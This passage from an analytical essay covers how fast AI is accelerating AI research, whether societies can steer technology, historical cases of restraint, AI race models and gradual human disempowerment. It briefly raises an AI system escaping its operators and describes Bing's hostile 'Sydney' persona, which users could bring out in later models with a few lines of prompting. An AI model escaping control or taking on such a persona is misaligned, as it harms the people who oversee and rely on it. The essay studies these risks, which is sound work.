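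OpenAI's November figures were more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. So an agent that sometimes completes a task of several days may still fail at more than half of much shorter ones. This labour can also be expensive, as some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 worth of computing in a day.

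| When and where | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Staff's estimate of their output with AI, compared with having none | 4 times (median) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | How much faster AI could make a small model's training code run | 52 times, up from 3 in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code each engineer merged per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
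| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents' work, compared with human researchers' | 3 times |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff's estimate of how much AI speeds up their own work | 12 times (average) |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed alone | 46% |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | Pace of benchmark progress, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

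The figures vary so much because they measure different things, and only METR's measures how fast the models themselves improve. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, but Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. The result for training code is impressive, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code run four times faster, but it depends on how inefficient the original code was.

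Staff estimates are also unreliable. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the fourfold gain its employees reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. In April Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thought this very unlikely. The October figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight.

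Even if people do work 12 times faster, models may not improve 12 times faster, because improving them also involves waiting for experiments and training runs. Suppose that people's own work takes half the time and waiting takes the other half. If AI makes only the work 12 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. This is close to METR's estimate, but the even split is made up.

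### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, draws on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra notes that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if each used to supply half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. She puts the figure at roughly two to three, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

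Software research needs both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, as in the square-root rule above. For software to improve two to three times as fast with the same compute for experiments, labour would have to become four to nine times as effective. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She says the figure is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12 from the staff polls. A tenfold gain would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, which would help more than having ten times as many employees, because they would get in each other's way.

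Cotra argues that if better models keep speeding up researchers, who then build better models sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that its own safety policy sets. Progress meets that threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it might reach the threshold imminently. METR's caveats matter here because, if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, twice that rate may fall short of the threshold.

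The extrapolation depends heavily on how labour and experiments combine. Under Cotra's square-root rule, raising the speed-up of researchers from 12 to 100 times would raise the speed-up of software progress from about 3.5 to 10 times. In the example with fixed waiting times, the same change would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.85 to 1.98 times. Both rules are roughly consistent with what METR saw in October, but they imply very different speed-ups for the following year. METR did not find bottlenecks, which is evidence for Cotra's rule, but Anthropic redacted details that would help an outsider judge how strong that evidence is.

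Her point about easy ideas also counts against rapid compounding. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, AI has to make researchers faster and faster just to keep progress at its new pace. Whether it can do more than that depends on r, and a single year of faster progress is not enough evidence to determine r. The evidence also comes mostly from well-specified tasks, while a superintelligence would have to be much better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

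Still, sounding extreme is not a good reason to dismiss the extrapolation. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Superintelligence within a year is possible if no bottleneck prevents it, but there is too little public evidence to estimate how likely that is.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is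 a reason to be careful with METR's result.

Much of this is compatible with Cotra's argument, because she is mainly concerned with what happens inside a laboratory. A company could build a superintelligence while hospitals, courts and factories went on much as before, at least for a time. Anthropic similarly says in its June essay that even if AI came to improve itself without human help, most people would feel the change only as fast as the slowest parts of society allowed.

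The real conflict between the two views is over harms that don't depend on adoption. An AI tutor can't change education until schools decide to use it, but an attacker can exploit a flaw in a hospital's software without the hospital adopting anything. An AI system that escaped its operators could also cause harm without anyone adopting it. Organisations' slowness to adopt technology offers little protection against these dangers.

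The organisations that are slow to adopt a technology are often the ones that have to respond to it, and they may be slow to do that too. A hospital that takes two years to approve an AI tool may also take months to install a security patch. In the delay formula, laboratories largely determine T, while governments, firms and courts largely determine d. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that institutions change slowly, people will have more time before AI transforms everyday life, but institutions will also respond slowly, so d will be long.

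They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Reform could shorten d, for instance by letting a regulator act on an early warning without waiting for a new law. Resilience helps even when d stays long. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers has more time to deal with an attack, even if no one predicted it.

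## How far societies have steered technology in the past

Slow institutions can still steer a technology if they act before the damage becomes permanent. But several philosophers, economists and engineers doubt that societies have ever steered technology much. If they are right, people never had much control over technology to lose.

### Whether technology drives itself

Technological determinism is historians' term for the idea that technology determines how a society is organised. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Determinism of this kind is compatible with control, because a society that could choose its technology would indirectly choose how it is organised. The threat to control comes from a further claim, that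 technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want.

In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world then taking shape. His subject was "technique", by which he meant any standardised method of getting the best result, including office routines and propaganda as well as machines. He thought that people adopt whichever method is measurably more efficient, and that this is no more a choice than deciding whether 4 is greater than 3.

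Ellul also thought that technique is "self-augmenting", meaning that each technique creates a need for others. For example, people installed waste disposal units in their sinks, the waste polluted the rivers, and engineers had to find a way of putting oxygen back into the water. He stated two laws of self-augmentation, that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it grows geometrically because techniques combine with one another.

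Some arithmetic supports the second law. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If combinations can be any size, each new technique doubles their number. But most combinations are useless, and we can't infer much from the number of possible combinations about how fast people find the good ones. Thorstad's figures on drug research suggest that finding them can get harder.

Ellul's claim about efficiency is also weaker than it looks, because people have to decide what to measure. The factory that makes the most cars per hour may not make the most per worker or injure the fewest people. Ellul mentioned firms that concentrated their plants as far as possible and then tried to disperse them again. He regarded the reversal as one more improvement in method, but somebody had to decide which results mattered.

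In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) made a more careful case that production technology develops in a roughly fixed order. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and they mostly advance by small steps. They are limited by what people already know and can make. To build a useful steam engine, for instance, James Watt needed large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons closely, and metalworkers could barely produce them.

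A fixed order of invention would limit societies' ability to steer technology less than it seems to. A society must master electricity before it can build a nuclear power station, but it need never build one. The order matters more to people who want a defence to arrive before a danger, since both may depend on the same earlier inventions.

Heilbroner also gave evidence against strict determinism. The French and then the English developed a system of making goods from interchangeable parts, but it failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He settled on a "soft determinism", in which technology and society shape each other. He thought technology seems to run by itself mainly in one period of history, when markets have set it loose and "the agencies for the control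 or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he is right, people lack control because they haven't yet built the institutions for it, and they still could.

### Drift and evolution

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) preferred the term "technological drift". In his account, nothing forces technology towards a particular end, but many innovations interact in ways that nobody intended.

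His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, a reindeer-herding people in northern Finland. In the 1960s they began using snowmobiles, which let them round up their reindeer in a single operation. They no longer needed to stay with the animals through the winter, so the herds became wild. The reindeer also had fewer calves, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families couldn't afford to buy and run the machines, sold their animals and gave up herding. Within a few years, a very equal society had become unequal. Although the Skolts had adopted the snowmobile deliberately, no one had chosen these effects.

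Winner thought that this kind of change undermines a common theory of democracy, in which people who stand to lose from something organise and bargain against it. People can't organise against an effect they don't foresee, and by the time they feel it, they can often do little except ask for compensation. He doubted that more research and better-informed pressure groups would solve the problem, although they would presumably help people recognise such effects sooner.

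In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for 40 years, rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology is the product of deliberate design. He thinks technology evolves, with engineers as the "agents of mutation". In his view, programming languages and existing software influence what engineers build more than their own decisions do, and users then determine which products survive. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so that in effect the sea designs them. Lee concludes that people aren't losing control of technology because they never had any. He thinks they can at best nudge it, though he adds that gentle nudging can still change its course.

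A technology's effects can look planned when they weren't. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus discusses the story that the New York planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered low bridges to keep buses full of poor passengers from reaching Long Island's beaches. Later research discredited the story, although it sounds plausible and Moses was openly prejudiced.

Technology can evolve and still be controlled. Dog breeders turned wolves into dachshunds by choosing which animals to breed, without designing any mutations. Laws can similarly influence which products survive. Lee accepts this, and recommends laws that change how people use technology as well as how companies make it. His disagreement with people who talk about control is therefore partly about what the word means. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, nudging is a form of control if it reliably achieves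 a goal. Lee argues more convincingly that nudging is often unreliable. Privacy laws, for example, have mostly given people more notices to click through.

### Hanson on past generations

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Robin Hanson argues that people's descendants will soon have very different values, even if nobody builds advanced AI. Anthropologists have found that human cultures are very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years these cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Earlier generations could not have prevented such changes in values either.

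Hanson argues in *No One Rules The World* that societies have rarely steered technology because coordination is hard. He says technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought, though his audiences often assume that people would stop a future most of them disliked. Ben Garfinkel makes the same point as Hanson in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the example of farming. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and new diseases would follow. Garfinkel thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while competition stays strong.

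Yet Hanson also complains that societies have restrained technology too much. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he blames fear for holding back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks people would otherwise have flying cars by now. He believes that about fifty years ago the public got an unusually vivid view of a nuclear-powered future and in effect voted against it.

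These two positions are consistent if stopping one technology is much easier than choosing what the whole world will become. Past generations seem to have had some ability to stop individual technologies but almost no ability to choose the world's overall direction. Avoiding an existential catastrophe may often require only the ability to stop a particular technology.

Drift has turned out well so far, but that is not very reassuring. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson says that people have benefited from change overall, but allows that "maybe we just got lucky". The people who judge the results also grew up with them. An IEET essay criticising Bostrom's view of existential risk draws on Winner's book to argue that people come to want whatever world they think most likely, because this makes them feel secure. Those who lost their way of life, or didn't survive the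 change, might have judged it differently.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People who agree to control a technology still have to decide when to act. Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that it is bad to act either early or late, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, describes it as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it easily.

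A new technology is easy to change because few people depend on it and its makers are still trying out designs, but regulators don't yet know what to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only once people deploy a technology, expand its use and build it into their economic and social lives. By then, according to Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma?*, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is harder, slower and more expensive.

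Leaded petrol followed this course. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale two years later. A ban would have cost little then. Half a century later, when governments began to restrict lead in petrol, refineries and car engines worldwide depended on it. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

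But ignorance was only part of the problem. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, and public health experts warned the following year that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. The companies that profited from the additive persuaded the government to let them continue. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reconsider Collingridge's work in light of accountability and public engagement. This history suggests that both are as necessary as better knowledge.

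Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He wanted people to make decisions that are easy to reverse, so that technologies stay controllable even after they come into wide use. Large scale, long construction times and competition make this harder. A country that gets its electricity from a few huge power stations, each taking ten years to build, will find it harder to change course than one that uses many small ones.

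Reversibility can be worth paying for. Suppose that a city is choosing between two heating systems. One costs $100 million to install and $900 million to replace, and the other costs $130 million to install and $300 million to replace. Let p be the chance that a system proves harmful and has to go, and suppose that it is the same for both. Their expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

100 + 900p and 130 + 300p

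The second system is cheaper if p is above 5%. The city only needs to know whether an unpleasant surprise is at least that likely, not what the harm might be.

Keeping options open doesn't work for every technology. Nobody can recall a germ that has spread around the world, or a method that thousands of people have learned. A company that pays more to keep its options open may also lose customers to one that doesn't. When a technology's first release could be irreversible, people have to act early, on incomplete knowledge, and they have sometimes done so.

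### Four attempts at restraint

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The moratorium held for about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Researchers could then do much of the postponed work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

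The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar precautions into guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them by withdrawing grants, but had no such power over private companies. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents failed to happen. In 1980 an American doctor, Martin Cline, tested recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, and lost some of his funding. Far more seriously, the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly beginning to use genetic engineering to make biological weapons, a subject the conference had left off its agenda. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause research, but it does not show that the pause prevented a disaster or that it could restrain a military.

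The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on CFCs, lasted much longer and covered far more people. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened it into an almost complete ban as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements.

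Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. There was also some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Using data from air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Enforcement succeeded partly because the gas drifted across borders, where other countries could measure it.

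Restraint was harder with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Garfinkel attributes this failure much more to politics than to how engineers designed the technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine.

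Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to civil nuclear technology. International inspectors check their facilities, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan a substitute for their own bombs. The treaty has slowed the spread of these weapons for more than half a century, though some countries might never have wanted them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several governments. The treaty also didn't stop the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

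In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins' children could inherit the changes. Scientists at an international summit had called such editing irresponsible three years earlier, and Chinese guidelines prohibited it, but he went ahead. Several American scientists had known of his plans and kept quiet. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime.

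More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but each can enforce its ban only within its own borders, so a determined clinic could move to a country without one. Few people have a strong reason to use edited embryos, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. By the end of 2025, the only known births from edited embryos were the twins and a third child from the same project. But American start-ups had begun raising money to develop the technique, so this may change. So far, this restraint is a counterexample to Ellul's claim that a surgical operation is no longer an object of choice once it becomes possible.

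Ellul could reply that his law of irreversible progress applies only to technique as a whole, and that people replaced CFCs with other products of chemistry. That is true, but it makes his law much less relevant to existential risk, because people need to halt only the inventions that would cause ruin, not all technical progress.

### The conditions for restraint, and AI

These are four famous cases in which people made a serious effort at restraint, so we can't infer from them how often restraint succeeds. There are many more technologies that nobody tried to restrain. But the four cases help explain why some restraints held better than others.

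| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Heritable editing | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, safer experiments | Yes, other chemicals | For some countries, an ally's protection | Usually, embryo testing | For some tasks, narrower systems |
| What can an enforcer control? | Research grants | A few large producers | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Clinics and medical licences | Advanced chips and large data centres |
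| Can outsiders detect cheating? | Often not | Yes, in the air | Usually, with inspections | Only if somebody talks | Large training runs perhaps, copied models hardly |
| How much does a cheat gain? | Some scientific credit | A little money | Great military power | Little so far | Possibly great wealth and power |
| How much harm can one violation do? | Unknown in 1974 | Very little | Up to millions of deaths | Harm to a few people and their descendants | Unknown, possibly global |

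A good substitute seems to have mattered most for CFCs and heritable editing. Fewer people want to cheat when they have one, so a fairly weak enforcer can deal with the rest. AI mostly lacks good substitutes. A hospital could use a system that only reads X-rays, but a company that wants to automate all kinds of office work has no obvious alternative to a general-purpose model.

As with nuclear weapons, anyone who cheated on an agreement to limit AI could gain a great deal. Governments were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely because the weapons require materials that are scarce and hard to produce. Advanced chips are also scarce, and only a few companies can make them, which is why many proposals for limiting AI focus on them. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways. Better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of capability, whereas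 a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. And a trained model is a set of files, so anyone who steals or downloads it can make as many copies as they like.

Agreement about the danger also helped. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as scientists became more certain of the harm CFCs caused, and Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do. AI experts still disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The Asilomar scientists had no proof of danger when they agreed to wait, but they were asking for only a few months' delay from a small profession that depended on public grants.

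On this evidence, restraining AI would be harder than in any of the four cases, of which nuclear weapons come closest. Restraint would probably be easiest before a company trains a dangerous model, while the company still needs many chips in one place. Once the model has spread, people could control almost nothing except how it is used.

### Why earlier drift was survivable

Humanity has survived thousands of years of technological drift, but two things limited the damage, and neither is certain to last. So even someone who agrees with Lee may have reason to fear further drift.

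First, technology depended on people. Mills, armies and governments could not function without workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so a society could not ruin most of its people without ruining itself. This gave the powerful a reason to keep large numbers of people alive, though it didn't guarantee anyone a good life, as the history of slavery shows. That reason would weaken if machines could do the work. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expected robots to eventually outperform humans at almost all tasks, though he thought it might take centuries.

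Second, most mistakes stayed local. When the Skolts' herds shrank, reindeer elsewhere were unaffected, and some of the herders who gave up herding could work for wages. Drift was often disastrous for particular peoples, including many hunter-gatherers whose land farmers took, but people elsewhere carried on. By contrast, nuclear weapons and engineered germs could harm everyone at once.

Faster change also makes drift more dangerous to the people living through it. In a 2012 comment on a paper about the intelligence explosion, Hanson noted that when change speeds up and lifespans don't shrink, older people see more change in their own lifetimes. They have to live alongside younger generations who are more powerful than they are and have values they dislike.

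One reply to Garfinkel's post suggests that humanity could lose the potential for control without ever having used it, just as a child can lose an inheritance before being old enough to spend it. Garfinkel had similarly suggested that humanity may get a rare chance to coordinate, take charge of its future and make some decisions permanent. He added that missing this chance would be bad only if the people who took it would choose a better future than the one that would come about without control. If they chose badly, their permanent decisions could leave later generations worse off than if nobody had been in control.

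## How competition and delegation take decisions out of human hands

People can lose the ability to steer technology through choices that are each sensible for the person making them but together lead to an outcome nobody chose. A company may take a risk because its rivals will take it anyway, and a manager may leave a decision to a machine because the machine usually decides better.

### A race in which cutting safety pays

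*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. The team then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

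Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains seε/µ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

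s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to pay for its own carelessness, while the advantage of cutting corners stays the same.

For example, suppose that µ is 2, meaning that the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With an enmity of 1, two teams choose total safety, but five teams choose a safety of 2/5 and face a 60% chance of disaster. If all five doubled their safety, the risk of disaster would fall to 20% and each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. But any one of them could then do better by lowering its safety again.

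In the model, the race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a team with a lead of Δ has to lower its safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, or the second team will find it worthwhile to overtake it by taking even fewer precautions. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore lowers its safety to 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

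The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case, and so does a higher µ, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting corners. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger too. If µ is 4, the enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

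These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The teams in the model also make a single choice, with no regulator and no chance to reach an agreement. In real life, precautions don't always slow a company down, because customers may prefer a reliable product. The result about knowledge is especially hard to use because secrecy might make a race safer but also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues admit. Still, the model shows that a race can be very dangerous even if every team would rather avoid a disaster.

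Governments may accept even larger risks than companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. The paper contrasts this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic bomb, which was at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. By the paper's account, Compton set this limit after Germany's defeat, when the Americans no longer feared losing the race for the bomb.

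### What competition selects for

Competition that lasts for generations changes who the competitors are. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a future in which minds can copy and modify themselves. Minds that did nothing but work and copy themselves would multiply faster than minds that also spent time on music, friendship and jokes. Eventually almost all activity might be work. Minds might even replace parts of themselves with more efficient components until no mind was conscious, while the economy went on producing ever more complex things.

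Small differences in growth are enough to cause this. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first group's wealth grows by 3% a year, and the second's by 2% because it spends some of its income on things it enjoys. After 500 years the second group is about 20,000 times richer than when it started, but it owns less than 1% of their combined wealth and has lost nearly all its influence.

Evolution produced human beings, with their music and jokes, so it might favour such things again. A peacock's tail is useful because it shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow one, and some human pleasures may also have begun as ways of showing off. Bostrom replied that future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their quality, such as letting an inspector examine them.

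Bostrom concluded that, under these conditions, only coordinated control of evolution could preserve what people value. In the example, a tax that took one percentage point from the faster group's growth would keep the two groups equal. But if one country refused to impose the tax, its economy would outgrow the others, so the policy would need what he calls a singleton, a single highest authority for the whole world, which could be a democracy or a dictatorship. He did not claim this future was likely. It requires minds that differ, pass their traits on to their copies and compete for limited resources, with no law strong enough to restrain them.

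### Why institutions have served people

People could lose their influence much sooner than in Bostrom's scenario, and without any AI trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen simply because companies and governments find machines more useful than people.

People influence large institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than the deliberate acts to keep institutions serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

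None of this makes delegation dangerous in itself. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the existential danger is that people permanently lose the means to revise what they have delegated.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas want to earn a living, and the customer's money comes mainly from their own work.

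Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI might do both. If it did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, most people would lose their wages and therefore much of their influence over what companies produce.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes very little time. Employers also pay social security contributions for people but not for machines. And if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so employers will have fewer people to hire and a stronger reason to use AI.

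In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines have taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers' position was secure.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence, like the slower-growing group in the example above. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

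### Culture

Until now, ideas have spread only through people. Many harmful ideas have still spread widely, but those that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an idea could spread widely even if it is very bad for people. Societies also need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they gradually have with email spam, and AI could produce new kinds faster than people learn to recognise them.

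Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and this material became part of the text that companies used to train later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. This shows that machines can preserve a pattern without anyone intending it. But Sydney became famous because people found it interesting, so it is poor evidence that culture can continue without people.

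People can lose influence over their culture without having less culture to enjoy. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate art than before and reach a wider audience, but they have little influence within the states that surround them. Humanity could likewise have plenty of books, films and songs but little say in how culture changes.

### The state

Governments had a reason to educate the public and, in many countries, to grant it rights, because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could take over much of this work and could also help a government detect a planned protest and stop it before it began.

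Suppose taxes on workers provide 80% of a government's revenue. A policy that cuts workers' incomes by a quarter costs the government about 20% of its revenue. If most of the revenue comes from AI companies and workers provide only 8%, the same policy costs about 2%. The government may still care about workers, but it would lose much less revenue by neglecting them.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other resources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI and recommends taxing its use soon, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. But it overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a lot on their citizens but give them little political power, which is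 closer to relative disempowerment. Norway remains a strong democracy despite its enormous oil wealth, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

### How losses in one sphere weaken the others

People who lost influence over the economy might not be able to protect themselves through the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can damage one another as easily as restrain one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

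Even a good remedy may create a similar problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers. If it regulates what AI systems may tell people, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct power would make them harder for the government to ignore, but it would also make it more important to protect them from manipulation.

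Humans can lose control of decisions without anyone plotting to take it from them. AI companies oppose some regulations to protect their profits, and states promote AI because other states do. People who enjoy the company of an AI system may want such relationships to become more acceptable.

The connections could equally work in people's favour, since voters who still have influence can use it to protect their incomes. How far the damage spreads depends on how strong the connections are. Suppose each loss of influence in one sphere causes further losses elsewhere that are k times as large. An initial loss of 5 percentage points then grows to 5/(1 − k) points in total, which is 10 points if k is 0.5 and 25 if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured k, and it may change over time.

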